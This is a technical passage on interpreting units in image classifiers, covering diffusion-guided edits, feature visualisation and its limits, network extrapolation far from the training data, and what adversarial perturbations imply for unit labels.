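Most of the methods above need a label or at least a guess before anyone can make the test image. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, let the unit's activation guide the edit, and read the label off the result. They use Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps under the guidance of an encoded text:

1. Find the starting noise and text codes that make the generator reproduce a real photograph x₀.
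2. Generate the picture x and compute the unit's activation φ(x).
3. Work backwards through the classifier and the generator to find how small changes to the noise and codes would alter the activation.
4. Make those changes and repeat.

To keep the animal in the picture the same, they subtract a penalty for changing it. In simplified form, the program maximises

φ(x) − w ‖S ∘ (x − x₀)‖²

where S is 1 for pixels on the animal and 0 elsewhere, ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, and w sets the strength of the penalty. To lower the unit's activation, the program uses −φ(x) instead.

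Augustin and colleagues edited images to raise or lower the activation of units that earlier researchers had marked as responding to something other than the class object. Raising the activation of a unit associated with fiddler crabs made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for a unit associated with prairie chickens. The animals hardly changed, but the network's confidence in the class changed greatly. These results favour *sand* and *dry grass* over the names of the animals as labels. They also suggest that later steps in the network use the background as evidence for the class.

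A related experiment edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to increase the activation of a feature that combines several units and contributes to the class "great white shark". The edits changed the surface of the water, and the network then classified both pictures as great white sharks. The boat and the alligator were still visible, and no part of a shark had appeared. The feature therefore seems to represent a certain kind of water surface, which is common in photographs of sharks.

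The method can also distinguish between units whose top photographs suggest the same label. Augustin and colleagues generated images for each of four units in another network that all respond to some kind of water. Each unit responded strongly to its own images but not to those made for the other three, so *water* is too broad a label for any of them.

Because the program was penalized for changing the crab but not the background, any increase in activation had to come mainly from the background. A unit that responds equally to sand and to a crab's shell could therefore produce the same edited pictures. Reversing the mask, so that the program may change only the crab, would test for this. The visible sand also may not be what raised the activation. The program is guided by the unit's response and can exploit small changes that people don't notice, though the generator makes this harder by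 keeping the picture realistic. Ordinary photographs of empty beaches would be a simple check, because their pixels haven't been adjusted to raise the unit's activation.

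## What can images optimised to excite a unit tell us?

Feature visualisation is an older method than the edits described above, and it usually starts from random noise rather than a photograph. It produces optimised pictures like the one Olah used as evidence that unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 detects dog heads.

### From noise to a picture

The program searches for the picture x that maximises

f(x) − λ R(x)

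where f(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the picture becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search uses gradient ascent, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out for the case without a penalty:

1. Start with a picture of random noise.
2. Work backwards through the network to find how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the activation. These values form the gradient, ∂f/∂x.
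3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the picture: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

This finds only a local maximum, a picture that no small change improves, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

Optimising an image without a penalty usually produces a speckled pattern that excites the unit strongly but shows nothing a person can recognise, so researchers add restrictions. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises SAE features, penalises large pixel values and total variation (differences between neighbouring pixels). It also randomly shifts, rescales, rotates and crops the image before each step, so a pattern builds up only if it excites the feature under most of these changes.

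Another approach searches only among pictures that a generator can produce. The generator turns a list of numbers, its latent code, into a picture, and gradient ascent adjusts the code instead of the pixels. *DEXTER* (2025) does something similar with Stable Diffusion by adjusting the encoded text prompt. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. The fur on a dog's head, for example, could come from either.

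### Why the penalty affects what the picture shows

Penalties have a similar problem. Suppose a unit receives two neighbouring pixels and returns 3x₁ − x₂, where positive values are light and negative values are dark. It responds most to a light pixel next to a dark one. With a penalty of ½(x₁² + x₂²) on large values, the best picture is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, which matches the unit's weights. If we add a penalty of ½(x₁ − x₂)² on differences between neighbours, the best picture becomes x₁ = 5/3 and x₂ = 1/3. Both pixels are then light, even though a light second pixel lowers the unit's activation.

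Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable picture under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). The penalty, λR(x), therefore acts as an assumption about which pictures are common, and the result mixes this assumption with the unit's preferences. For example, a smoothness penalty produces smooth pictures even for a unit that responds to fine hair. Fel and colleagues note that blurring the picture at each step, another common restriction, can also remove genuine edges.

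The most probable picture may also be quite atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. Similarly, an optimised picture can combine everything that excites a unit far more fully than any photograph does.

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, treats a picture as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average over ImageNet's photographs and optimises only the waves' positions. At each step, it also crops the picture at random and adds noise. When Fel and colleagues left out the cropping and noise for one vision transformer, the pictures' class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like photographs of the class. A recognisable visualisation therefore usually excites the unit much less than the most exciting picture would.

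### The case for optimised pictures

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, describe the main argument for the method before testing it. Dog eyes and dog faces appear together in photographs, so it is hard to tell which of them excites a unit. An optimised picture starts with neither, and optimisation adds only what raises the unit's activation. If the finished picture contains eyes but no faces, the unit evidently doesn't need the rest of the face. Cammarata and colleagues used optimised pictures this way to argue that curves themselves excite the curve units.

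The features missing from an optimised picture are better evidence about the unit than the features in it. Suppose the dog unit's activation is 10 times the strength of a head plus 1 times the strength of fur. Adding fur raises the activation slightly, so the program adds it, and the picture shows a furry head. Weights of 5 and 5 could produce much the same picture, so we can't infer from it that the head matters ten times as much as the fur. A picture of a bare head would be better evidence, because it would suggest that fur adds nothing, but the researcher would still have to check that a smoothness penalty hadn't removed the fur.

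### Do visualisations and photographs excite a unit in the same way?

An optimised image is far from the training distribution, so using it as evidence depends on the same-mechanism assumption. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on an unmodified InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used last-layer units, each of which represents one class, so it was clear which photographs to compare with each visualisation.

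For each earlier layer, they recorded the activations produced by, for example, a crocodile visualisation and by photographs of crocodiles. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations from highest to lowest for each picture and measures how well the two rankings agree. Comparisons between photographs set the scale:

path similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

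Here r_vis is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, r_same that between photographs of the same class, and r_diff that between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the crocodile visualisation is as similar to crocodile photographs as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is only as similar to them as a photograph of a pizza is. For example, if r_vis, r_same and r_diff were 0.32, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.2.

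The average score was close to zero through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. This rise is expected, because the program optimised the pictures to excite a unit at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of picture reach the class unit largely by different paths, which casts doubt on whether visualisations explain how the network processes photographs.

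This is good evidence against taking the same-mechanism assumption for granted, at least for class units and the standard method of visualisation. It is weaker evidence that the paths have nothing in common. In the earliest layers, two crocodile photographs are probably only slightly more alike than a photograph of a crocodile and one of a pizza, so r_same − r_diff is small and a low score means less there than in the middle layers. The measure also includes every unit in a layer, so a visualisation covered in repeated scales and eyes could differ from a photograph in thousands of activations that barely affect the crocodile unit. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the class score would give a more direct test.

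### Silent units

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, whose activation is zero for every image in ImageNet's training set. They treat each position in a channel as a separate unit and call a channel silent only if all its positions are silent.

| Network | Silent units | Silent channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100,585 (4.36%) | 8 (0.20%) |
| ResNet-50 | 218,994 (2.28%) | 156 (0.69%) |
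| ResNet-152 | 669,973 (3.18%) | 433 (0.60%) |
| InceptionV1 | 11 | 0 |

The share of channels is a better guide than the share of units to how many labels could be affected, because a single channel in an early layer has thousands of positions. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 112 by 112 positions, so if all eight silent channels were in that layer, they would account for 100,352 of the 100,585 silent units.

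For one layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues visualised five silent channels and five that fire for photographs. The two groups of visualisations did not obviously differ. A researcher who saw only the visualisations might confidently label a channel that has never responded to a training photograph. The visualisations show what would excite a channel if it appeared, but they are not evidence that the network uses the channel to classify anything.

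Checking the channel's activations on photographs would reveal this mistake immediately. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against relying on visualisations alone than against the usual practice of viewing them next to the photographs that activate the channel most. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that silent units may contribute to the low path similarity. However, only 11 units are silent in InceptionV1, where they measured path similarity, so silent units can explain almost none of the result.

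Images optimised to excite a unit don't show its outgoing connections. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski studied a small network that judged the shape of surfaces from their shading. Some of its units looked like edge detectors based on the inputs that excited them, but their outgoing connections showed that the network used them to tell whether a surface was convex or concave.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately alter a network's visualisations while hardly changing how it classifies photographs, so relying on visualisations also requires trusting whoever supplied the network.

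### The impossibility theorem

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what visualisations could guarantee in principle. Suppose a researcher knows which images excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each, and wants to predict the unit's activation for any other image. If activations run from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time is never wrong by more than 0.5.

According to the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between a unit's lowest and highest activations. For any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same most and least activating pictures, and the same activations for them, on which the method's worst error is at least half that range. A second theorem shows that no method can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a new picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

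For example, one unit might respond to dog heads and another to fur. Both could respond most to the same furry dog head and least to the same blank picture, but a fur hat would excite only the second unit. A method that uses only the images with the highest and lowest responses has to give the same prediction for both units, so it will be wrong about the hat for at least one of them.

Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, even a trained one, doesn't help, and neither does knowing that its activation never falls when a pixel value rises. Guaranteeing exact predictions requires a much stronger assumption, such as that the unit's activation is constant or is a straight-line function of a single input number. For the easier question, knowing that activation changes only slowly from one picture to a similar one can be enough.

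The theorems concern worst-case guarantees. A method could predict a unit's response correctly for nearly every picture and still fail this standard because of one exception. The theorems also don't establish how often training produces pairs of units that differ so much but share the same extremes. In practice, a researcher can also use several visualisations, the network's weights and its activations on photographs. Top photographs alone are no more reliable, since an arbitrary function could still respond in any way to pictures outside a list of 60. Geirhos and colleagues say their findings don't make feature visualisation a "dead end", and they recommend designing networks whose structure makes the visualisations more reliable.

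### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could use visualisations to choose which of two images would excite a unit more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so visualisations can be informative even without a guarantee that they will be. But people were more accurate, faster and more confident when they used photographs that strongly excite the unit.

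Choosing between two different photographs may not require knowing what causes the response. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a harder test, in which people had to predict the effect of hiding part of a picture:

1. Take a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1.
2. Make two copies and cover a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy, the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other it is where the activation stays highest.
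3. Show a participant nine reference pictures for the unit, and ask which copy excites the unit more.

Fifty people took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference pictures. People were right 67% of the time with optimised pictures, and between 66% and 67% of the time with top photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. They scored 60% without reference pictures, the only result that differed significantly from the others. Two simple rules that ignore the references, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%. The two researchers who designed the task did only one to six percentage points better than the other participants.

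These results are evidence against the claim that optimised pictures help people understand causes better than photographs do. But even the blurred photographs, which highlight the important patch, gave no advantage, so the results don't show that optimised pictures are especially bad. The units themselves are probably part of the difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues chose them at random, and accuracy was close to chance for many but high for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. Geirhos and colleagues later found very preliminary evidence that people understand a unit better when the gradient keeps nearly the same direction over the first steps of the optimisation.

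The test also wasn't well suited to detecting the advantage that supporters claim. InceptionV1 normally takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so the square covers about a sixth of the picture and could hide a dog's eye, snout and some of its fur together. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed square limits how precisely the task can isolate a cause. The test also used only altered ImageNet photographs. To find out whether visualisations help people distinguish *dog head* from *fur*, the experimenters would have to ask for predictions about fur hats or line drawings of dogs.

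Fel and colleagues used a similar task with 174 people and the class units of three networks. People who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than people who saw pictures made by the standard method. The standard pictures gave no significant improvement over seeing no visualisations. The choice of penalty therefore affects what people learn. The experiment had no group that saw top photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help people as much as those photographs do.

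### Keeping the picture close to a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds directly to the finding about path similarity. Its program starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early processing of the picture close to its processing of the photograph. It also applies the same random crops and noise to both pictures at each step, so that the comparison stays fair.

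With a suitable λ, the activations for these pictures correlated more closely with those for photographs of the class than the photographs' activations did with one another. This shows that an optimised picture doesn't have to take an unusual path. The result is less surprising given that the program starts on a natural path and the penalty discourages departures from it, at least in the early layers.

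The program's changes to a photograph do not always show what excited the unit in the original. If the program sharpens an iguana's scales, the scales may already have been exciting the unit. But when it raised the "school bus" score for a photograph of an iguana, it made large changes even though nothing in the original had excited that unit. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends hiding changes in areas that had little effect on the unit in the original photograph.

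The experimenters also tested whether accentuated pictures help people explain unusual responses. They chose photographs that excite a unit strongly but produce network activations unlike those of its top photographs. Participants then had to choose which of two similar photographs would also excite the unit. They were right 58.4% of the time with the accentuated picture, 55.9% with top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about five points each, twice the gap between the first two results, so the experiment is weak evidence that accentuated pictures are better than photographs.

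In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) choose reference photographs that excite the unit, then make a picture whose activations in selected layers have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. Suppose one channel has activations of 9, 0 and 5 at three positions in the new picture, and 1, 0 and 2 in the reference photograph. The program sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, so it pushes the 9 towards 2 and the 5 towards 1. This discourages the repetition common in older visualisations, because a picture full of eyes, for example, would have more high values than the reference photographs.

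Copying the photographs' activations could also copy their irrelevant contents. If a unit responds to birds' beaks and the reference photographs contain grass, the new picture would contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. When the estimate is correct, the grass disappears. Optimisation was supposed to separate what causes the unit's response from what usually appears alongside it, but in this method that separation depends on the estimate.

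VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise. CLIP identified the class of 66.6% of them for ResNet-50, close to the 69.1% for real photographs and far above the 12.9% for MACO's pictures. VITAL's pictures also received better ratings in a study with 58 people. One task was to judge how well a picture matched photographs that strongly excite the unit. VITAL uses such photographs to make its pictures, so a high rating on this task shows that the method achieved its aim, but not that the photographs reveal the unit's content.

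Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion generator in a different way. Instead of looking for one extreme picture, their method draws samples from a distribution proportional to

p(x) exp(β f(x))

where p(x) is the generator's estimate of how common a picture is and β sets how strongly the activation counts. They tried this on 100 SAE features from DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method scored 2.92, MACO 1.92 and a method that adjusts text prompts 1.95. All three sets excited the features about equally, so the clearer pictures didn't come at the cost of a much weaker response. But the raters judged clarity, and a generator can draw a very clear picture of something that merely accompanies the feature's content.

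Staying close to natural pictures can also bring back the confounding that made photographs inconclusive. Suppose that photographs show a thousand furry dog heads for every bare one, and that a unit responds equally to both. The factor exp(β f(x)) is then the same for both kinds of head, so the samples will have about the same ratio, and fur will seem to matter although it adds nothing to the activation. For a unit that responds only to fur, the samples should include cats, bears and rugs, because ordinary photographs contain plenty of fur without dogs' heads. How well the method can separate two properties therefore depends on how often photographs show one without the other.

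Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a search that favours natural pictures may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. A researcher could check for this by repeating the search with a weaker preference. If the fur disappears from the dog unit's pictures while the eyes and snout remain, the fur probably came from the preference and not from the unit.

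## When does a response far from the data reflect the network's arithmetic rather than content?

Optimised images, and sometimes drawings or patches of noise, can excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Such a response may have little to do with the property in the unit's label. The unit has an activation for every possible grid of pixels, but training fits the network only to the training photographs. For very different images, the activation depends on how the learned weights happen to extrapolate.

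### Straight lines beyond the data

As long as no ReLU in the network switches between returning zero and passing its input on, the network only multiplies and adds, so each unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Each activation is therefore a piecewise linear function of the pixels, meaning that the possible pictures fall into a finite number of regions, each with its own weighted sum.

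Now multiply every pixel of a picture x by a growing factor α. The pictures αx lie on a ray, a straight line that starts at the all-zero picture and passes through x. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what happens far along it:

1. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
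2. A ray that has left a region therefore can't return to it.
3. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. From there on, the output is a straight-line function of α.

Their proof concerns class scores, but it also applies to a hidden unit, which is the output of a shorter ReLU network. Because the unit's activation can't fall below zero, it either grows linearly or stays constant once the input is far enough along the ray. This holds whatever the unit detects in photographs.

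For class scores, the result is extreme confidence. Suppose two scores grow as 0.10α and 0.05α. At α = 100 the first leads by 5, which gives it a probability of 99.3%, and at α = 200 the probability is 99.995%. Hein and colleagues show that the network becomes nearly certain about almost any picture scaled up far enough. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, which scores a picture by its distance from stored examples, all classes become about equally likely far from the data.

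*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) adds that the output of trained two-layer ReLU networks starts to follow a straight line soon after the input leaves the training range. Many newer networks replace the ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve that is nearly zero on one side and nearly a straight line on the other. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged in both directions, although the curve's shape might suggest that the output would grow in one direction and flatten in the other.

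### Three units that agree on the training data

A small example shows how little the training data may determine. Let x be some quantity that ranges from 0 to 4 in training, and let

u(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + c·ReLU(x − 3) )

Here are its activations for three values of the weight c:

| x | c = 0.9 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
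| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |

Above x = 3, the sum inside the outer ReLU is (c − 1)(x − 3). For c = 0.9 it is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero, as it does for c = 1. For c = 1.1 it is positive and grows without limit as x increases. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the activations for c = 1 and c = 1.1 differ by only 0.0125 on average, so training does little to select one over the other.

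On the training data, *x close to 2* is a good label for all three units. At x = 100, the third unit's response is nearly ten times its usual peak, but only because of a leftover slope of 0.1 that hardly mattered in training. Someone who tested it there without knowing this might change its label to *large x*.

Hein and colleagues also found that two networks can classify photographs equally well but respond very differently to noise. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and another on the same photographs plus noise images, for which it had to give every class the same probability. Both misclassified 8.87% of new photographs. On new noise images, the first network gave its top class an average probability of 82.5%, while the second gave its top class 10.0%.

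### Pixel values are bounded

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 255), so a real image can't be multiplied by 100. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They scaled random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. They then set all values above 1 to 1. For each of the four networks, confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

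This shows that networks can be overconfident about permitted pictures, but the theorem doesn't explain that overconfidence. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1, the median factor for CIFAR-10, pushes about 88% of its values above 1. Cutting those values back to 1 leaves a mostly white picture with scattered specks, which isn't far along any ray.

The limit on pixels does not keep the values inside the network within their usual range, however, because a drawn or optimised picture can match a unit's weights pixel by pixel, which photographs rarely do. In the example above, x might be such an internal value. If the pixel limits kept x below 8, the third unit would reach at most 0.5, half its normal peak. This moderate distortion could still mislead someone who counts any clear response as a detection.

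### Abnormally large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, recorded the activations of the units just before the class scores in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The units had similar average activations on ImageNet photographs. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the averages were very uneven, with a few units far above the rest.

These large values affect the class scores. Sun and colleagues capped every activation at 1.0, which is higher than 90% of activations on familiar photographs. They used the class scores to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The cap reduced the share of iNaturalist pictures wrongly accepted as familiar from 55.7% to 20.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.1% to 73.8%.

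Uneven averages alone don't show that any unit responded incorrectly. ImageNet covers 1,000 varied classes, so a petal unit and a wheel unit may have about the same average. On pictures of plants and animals, the petal unit's average will be higher and the wheel unit's lower, even if both respond correctly. Averages over only ImageNet's plants and animals would be a fairer comparison. But Sun and colleagues also found the uneven pattern with random noise, which contains no petals or wheels, so subject matter can't fully explain it.

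They suggest that batch normalisation is partly responsible. This step rescales a value z using its mean and standard deviation in training:

z′ = γ (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where training sets γ and β. Suppose the training mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5. If z averages 4 on unfamiliar pictures, the fraction averages 4 instead of 0. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the mean and standard deviation from iNaturalist pictures, the abnormal activations disappeared.

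If recalculating the batch normalisation statistics evens out activations across collections, that is weaker evidence than it seems that batch normalisation made them uneven. Recalculation gives each rescaled value the same average and spread for any collection, whatever caused the difference, so it would also remove a petal unit's correct preference for a collection full of flowers. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also showed uneven activations, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

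### Shrinkage towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs. The networks' outputs also drifted towards a constant, the best answer a network could give without seeing the picture. For a classifier trained on equally common classes, that constant gives every class the same probability.

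Some of the networks predicted a number together with a margin of error. The margin grew on unfamiliar pictures, so the outputs weren't simply getting smaller. This growth is expected if the network is reverting to the best guess it could make without seeing the picture.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer's weights respond mainly to certain directions in the previous layer's activation space, and unfamiliar pictures produce activations that lie partly outside those directions. For instance, a layer that uses only the first coordinate receives 3 from the activations (3, 0.5) but 1 from (1, 2.9), although the two have almost the same length. If this effect cuts the signal by 40% at each of four layers, relative to a familiar picture, about 13% of the normal signal remains at the end. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds.

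This is one way a line drawing could fail to engage the dog unit's usual mechanism and leave the unit's output at zero. The unit could also give the same small response to every unfamiliar picture if the constants alone push it above zero.

Shrinkage has exceptions, and one of them may reflect content. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces weakened the signal, but scattered pixel noise strengthened it, and the predicted ages rose. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise activated the network much as an old face does, and *uneven texture* would be a better label than *wrinkles* for whatever part of the network responded.

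### How both patterns can occur in one network

A few units can have large activations even when the overall signal is weaker. Suppose a familiar picture gives each of 100 units an activation of 1, while an unfamiliar one gives 95 of them an activation of 0.5 and the other five an activation of 3. The sum of the squared activations falls from 100 to about 69. A class score that adds up the activations of 20 units, including one of those five, falls from 20 to 12.5.

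Recent measurements on ResNet-50 are consistent with this account. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the network's activations resemble the positive half of a Gaussian distribution on in-distribution images and the positive half of a Laplacian on out-of-distribution images. For the same mean, the half-Laplacian has more values near zero and more very large ones, with 1.8% of its values exceeding four times the mean, compared with 0.14% for the half-Gaussian.

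Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted each picture's activations by size and averaged the sorted lists. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, the strongest activations were higher for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones, and the weakest were lower. But the class scores were weaker for unfamiliar pictures. A measure of these scores, which is close to the highest score when one class leads clearly, averaged 12.3 for unfamiliar pictures and 17.2 for familiar ones.

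In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, unfamiliar pictures had weaker top activations and stronger low ones, and their class scores were again lower. Unfamiliar pictures therefore do not always produce abnormally large activations, and an experimenter has to measure the activations in the network under study.

Capping large positive activations makes less sense in many newer networks, where the activations before the class scores can also be negative. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, and eight of them allow negative values at this point. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise finds that detection methods based on reshaping activations work best on networks like ResNet.

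The result also depends on how a researcher summarises a channel's response. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of textures and found that the two collections consistently differed more in a channel's maximum than in its average. On a 7 by 7 grid, a single peak of 9.8 with zeros elsewhere has the same average as 0.2 at every position, although the two responses suggest quite different labels.

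### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, usually too small to notice, calculated to change the network's output. It can work because many small terms add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of these, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 changes the output by 15, while random changes of the same size typically change it by about 0.04.

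If such a perturbation makes the dog unit fire for a photograph of a teapot, that seems to be evidence against the label *dog head*, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the perturbation works.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the class well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. In one experiment they perturbed pictures so that a network would assign them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained on these pictures could classify ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations had been meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats from pictures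 that look like dogs.

This is good evidence that some perturbations contain information about the class, but it doesn't show that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the predictive patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

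The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. People can name the content of such a unit, but the label *dog head* would be too broad.

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, accepts that the patterns may be useful for prediction but suggests that they could be artefacts, meaning patterns that come partly from the instrument, like lens flare in a photograph. Someone who understands lenses can use flare to work out where the sun was, even though the flare isn't an object in the scene. Similarly, a pattern could help a network to identify dogs without being a property of dogs that other instruments would find. A label based on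 that pattern might then hold only for networks that process pictures in the same way.

A further explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units. Suppose the dog unit has a weight of 1 from a dog-head feature and 0.1 from each of twenty unrelated features. In photographs only one or two of the twenty are active at once, so they add little. A perturbation that raises all twenty to 1 adds 2, twice as much as a dog head does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability in toy networks. The relation is less simple in larger networks. Adversarial training, which trains networks on perturbed pictures to make them more robust, should reduce superposition if superposition causes the vulnerability, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that it doesn't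 always do so.

These explanations have different consequences for the dog unit's label:

| Why the perturbation excites the unit | Consequence for *dog head* | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a brittle pattern that also accompanies dogs in photographs | The label leaves out something the unit responds to | Remove the pattern from ordinary dog photographs and see whether the activation falls |
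| It adds traces of a small part, such as a nose | The label is too broad | Show the part without the rest of the head |
| It exploits a blind spot in one set of weights | No reason to change the label for photographs | Try the perturbation on similar units in separately trained networks |
| It activates many unrelated features at once | No reason to change the label for photographs | Trace the activation back and count the contributions |

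Several explanations can be true of the same unit, and the tests aren't conclusive. For example, separately trained networks of the same design may share an artefact, so a perturbation that works on all of them doesn't necessarily contain a property of dogs.

### Controls for an unusual picture

Suppose the dog unit has an activation of 5 for a line drawing of a dog. A matched noise image can show how much of this activation is due to features of the drawing other than the dog's shape. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures, then blurred them and restored the full range of brightness. If an experimenter did the same with the drawing and the activation was still 4.5, the dog's shape would contribute little. But shuffling also breaks up the lines, so it can't replace a test on line drawings of other objects.

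Scaling the input shows whether the response depends more on the input's strength than on its form. The experimenter can reduce the drawing's contrast in steps and plot the activation. In the worked example with c = 1.1, inputs of 25, 50 and 100 give activations of 2.2, 4.7 and 9.7, so the activation roughly doubles when the input doubles, even though the unit is supposed to prefer values near 2. A unit may also respond less to a faint photograph of a dog, so the experimenter needs to vary the contrast of the photographs too. A drawing that excites the unit only at a contrast far above that of the photographs is poor evidence for the label.

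Normalising the activations corrects for a layer that is unusually active or quiet as a whole. *MM++* (2026) divides each activation in a layer by the layer's norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. If the dog unit returns 6 for a drawing when the norm is 60, and 3 for a photograph when the norm is 15, the normalised values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the drawing excites the unit half as much as the photograph does relative to the layer's overall activity. Normalising can also recover a weak preference that shrinkage would hide.

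Dividing by length can't correct everything, because unfamiliar pictures also change how activity is distributed among the units. Guglielmo and Masana found that replacing each sorted list of activations with the average list for familiar pictures improved two detection methods more than matching the length did. An experimenter should therefore report the raw activation as well as the normalised one.

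The remaining control is to compare the unit with others in its layer, measuring each against its own responses to photographs. The drawing might push the dog unit above 99% of its activations on photographs. If 200 of the layer's 500 units, including those for wheels and teapots, are equally far above their usual levels, the drawing excites the layer in general. If only the dog unit and a few units for ears and snouts stand out, and they don't stand out for the shuffled drawing, the response is much better evidence for *dog head*.

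## Is an unexpected response a mistake, or part of what the unit means?

Suppose the network trained on a version of ImageNet with all the mops removed (ImageNet labels them "swab"), and the dog unit fires for a photograph of a mop, which is now out-of-distribution. The response is a mistake if the unit represents only dogs, but correct if it represents both dogs and mops. We can't use the training photographs to choose between the labels *dog* and *dog or mop*, because both fit those photographs equally well.

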